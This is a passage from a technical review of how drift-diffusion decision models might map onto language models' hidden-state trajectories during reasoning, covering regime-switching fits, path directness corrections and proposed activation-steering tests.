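V picks out the 40 directions, z is the current regime, and M_z and b_z determine where the state tends to move in that regime. The process can switch regimes after any sentence. On new traces, the model explained about 68 percent of the variation in the next state, compared with 51 percent for a linear model with one regime. The researchers interpret the regimes as phases such as breaking down a problem, exploring, or getting stuck.

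The hidden state's typical movement is called "drift", but it has a direction and a speed in a space of thousands of dimensions, while the drift rate v of a decision model is a single number. Most of the movement may have nothing to do with the answer. When a model finishes restating the question of whether 1,003 is prime and starts dividing, its hidden state may move a long way while its leaning towards "prime" stays the same.

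A researcher could connect the two kinds of drift by finding the direction in hidden-state space that best predicts the answer a model would give if interrupted. Movement along that direction would be a candidate for X, the balance of evidence, and the researcher could compare its average speed with the fitted v. The comparison would need several questions of different difficulty, because almost any quantity that grows during a trace would match v on a single question.

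The study's misinformation experiment comes closer to measuring a decision. The researchers inserted false claims into the reasoning of Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B-IT and repeatedly measured the probability that each model would call the claim true. This probability usually stayed near 0 or rose sharply to near 1. A three-regime version of the fitted model predicted the final belief correctly in 88 percent of cases for Llama and 85 percent for Gemma. The sharp rises look more like switches than gradual accumulation, but many came just after a false claim, and a diffusion process would also move quickly if strong evidence arrived all at once.

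The fitted movement also depends heavily on the language model. A fit to Llama-2-70B's traces on grade-school maths explained 73 percent of the variation in Llama's later traces on that task, but only 48 percent of the variation in Mistral 7B's. So researchers would have to find the internal counterparts of caution or evidence quality separately for each model.

### Comparing paths of different lengths

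A long trace could come from the same internal process running for longer, or from a different process. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) tried to distinguish these in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* by comparing the shapes of hidden-state paths. They gave 500 programming problems, 500 maths problems and 500 logic puzzles to six reasoning models and to ordinary models from the same families. Their main measure is directness, the straight-line distance from the start of a path to its end divided by the path's length.

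Length distorts this measure. A random walk of 100 equal steps typically ends about 10 steps from its start, which gives a directness of 0.1. A walk of 400 steps ends about 20 steps away, which gives 0.05. The longer path looks less direct even though each step follows the same rule. Gjølbye and colleagues therefore used regression to remove the part of directness that the logarithm of trace length could predict, then correlated the rest with problem difficulty.

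| | Reasoning models | Ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Maths | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Logic puzzles | +0.26 | +0.24 |

Before the correction, the typical correlation for reasoning models on programming problems was −0.73. After the correction, harder problems tended to have more direct paths. If this is right, a reasoning model both writes more and does something different on hard programming problems, so a diffusion model in which only the drift rate changes with difficulty would be incomplete.

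However, the result depends on the correction. Another common method, which takes the logarithm of both directness and length, gave corrected values unrelated to the main ones across models. Comparing traces of similar length gave values that tended to go in the opposite direction from the main ones. The difference between reasoning and ordinary models on programming problems remained under all four corrections tested, although its size varied. The safest conclusion is that path shape differs between the two types of model on programming problems, but its exact relation to difficulty is still uncertain.

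The same study shows that a model can contain linearly readable information about a problem's difficulty without using it in that form to decide how long to reason. A linear predictor could partly read difficulty from the hidden states of a 7B reasoning model. But pushing the hidden state along the difficulty direction during reasoning, by up to three standard deviations either way, changed trace length by no more than about 5 percent. Pushing it in a random direction had much the same effect on the shape of the path. Removing all the linearly readable difficulty information from recorded paths also left the correlation with difficulty unchanged.

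### Changing one internal state

The missing test is to intervene inside the model. Researchers would find an internal state that seems to correspond to one parameter, change it while the model reasons, and refit the diffusion model to see whether only that parameter changes. This is the selective influence test with a change to the activations instead of the prompt.

To test the caution parameter, researchers could start with a model whose fitted boundaries widen when the prompt includes an instruction to be careful. They would record its activations under the careful and quick instructions, at points where it has written the same number of tokens and favours an answer equally strongly. The average difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction to add or subtract during new runs that include no instruction about care. They should find the direction on one set of questions,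 test it on another, and compare its effect with that of random directions of the same size.

The table shows what the diffusion model predicts for three internal changes. The unchanged model has v = 1, a = 2, s = 1 and 300 tokens of wording.

| Internal change | Accuracy | Mean trace | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 1,062 tokens | 585 |
| Caution falls by a quarter | 82% | 776 tokens | 375 |
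| Evidence quality falls by a quarter | 82% | 1,147 tokens | 667 |
| Wording falls by 286 tokens | 88% | 776 tokens | 585 |

Lower caution and weaker evidence reduce accuracy equally, but lower caution shortens the trace while weaker evidence lengthens it. Less wording shortens the trace as much as lower caution does, but has a different effect on accuracy and the spread of trace lengths. Dong and colleagues' steering experiments moved a model's criterion while barely changing its sensitivity, which suggests that such precise changes are possible, but the experiments measured answers, not trace lengths.

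A direction could also shorten traces just by making the closing tag more likely at every step. This would lower accuracy too, and might appear as lower caution in a fitted model. Researchers could check by interrupting traces and measuring the probability of each answer. If the direction lowers a boundary, traces should still end when the model's preference for one answer reaches a consistent strength, though a weaker one than before. If the direction only makes the closing tag more likely, traces should end at many different strengths of preference.

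If nothing changes, the direction may not affect the decision, as seems to be true of the difficulty direction, or the push may have been too weak. Researchers should therefore test several strengths and confirm that the strongest changes the model's output in some way. A positive result for caution would be more convincing if a second direction in the same model, found by comparing clear evidence with weak evidence, changed the drift rate but not the boundaries.
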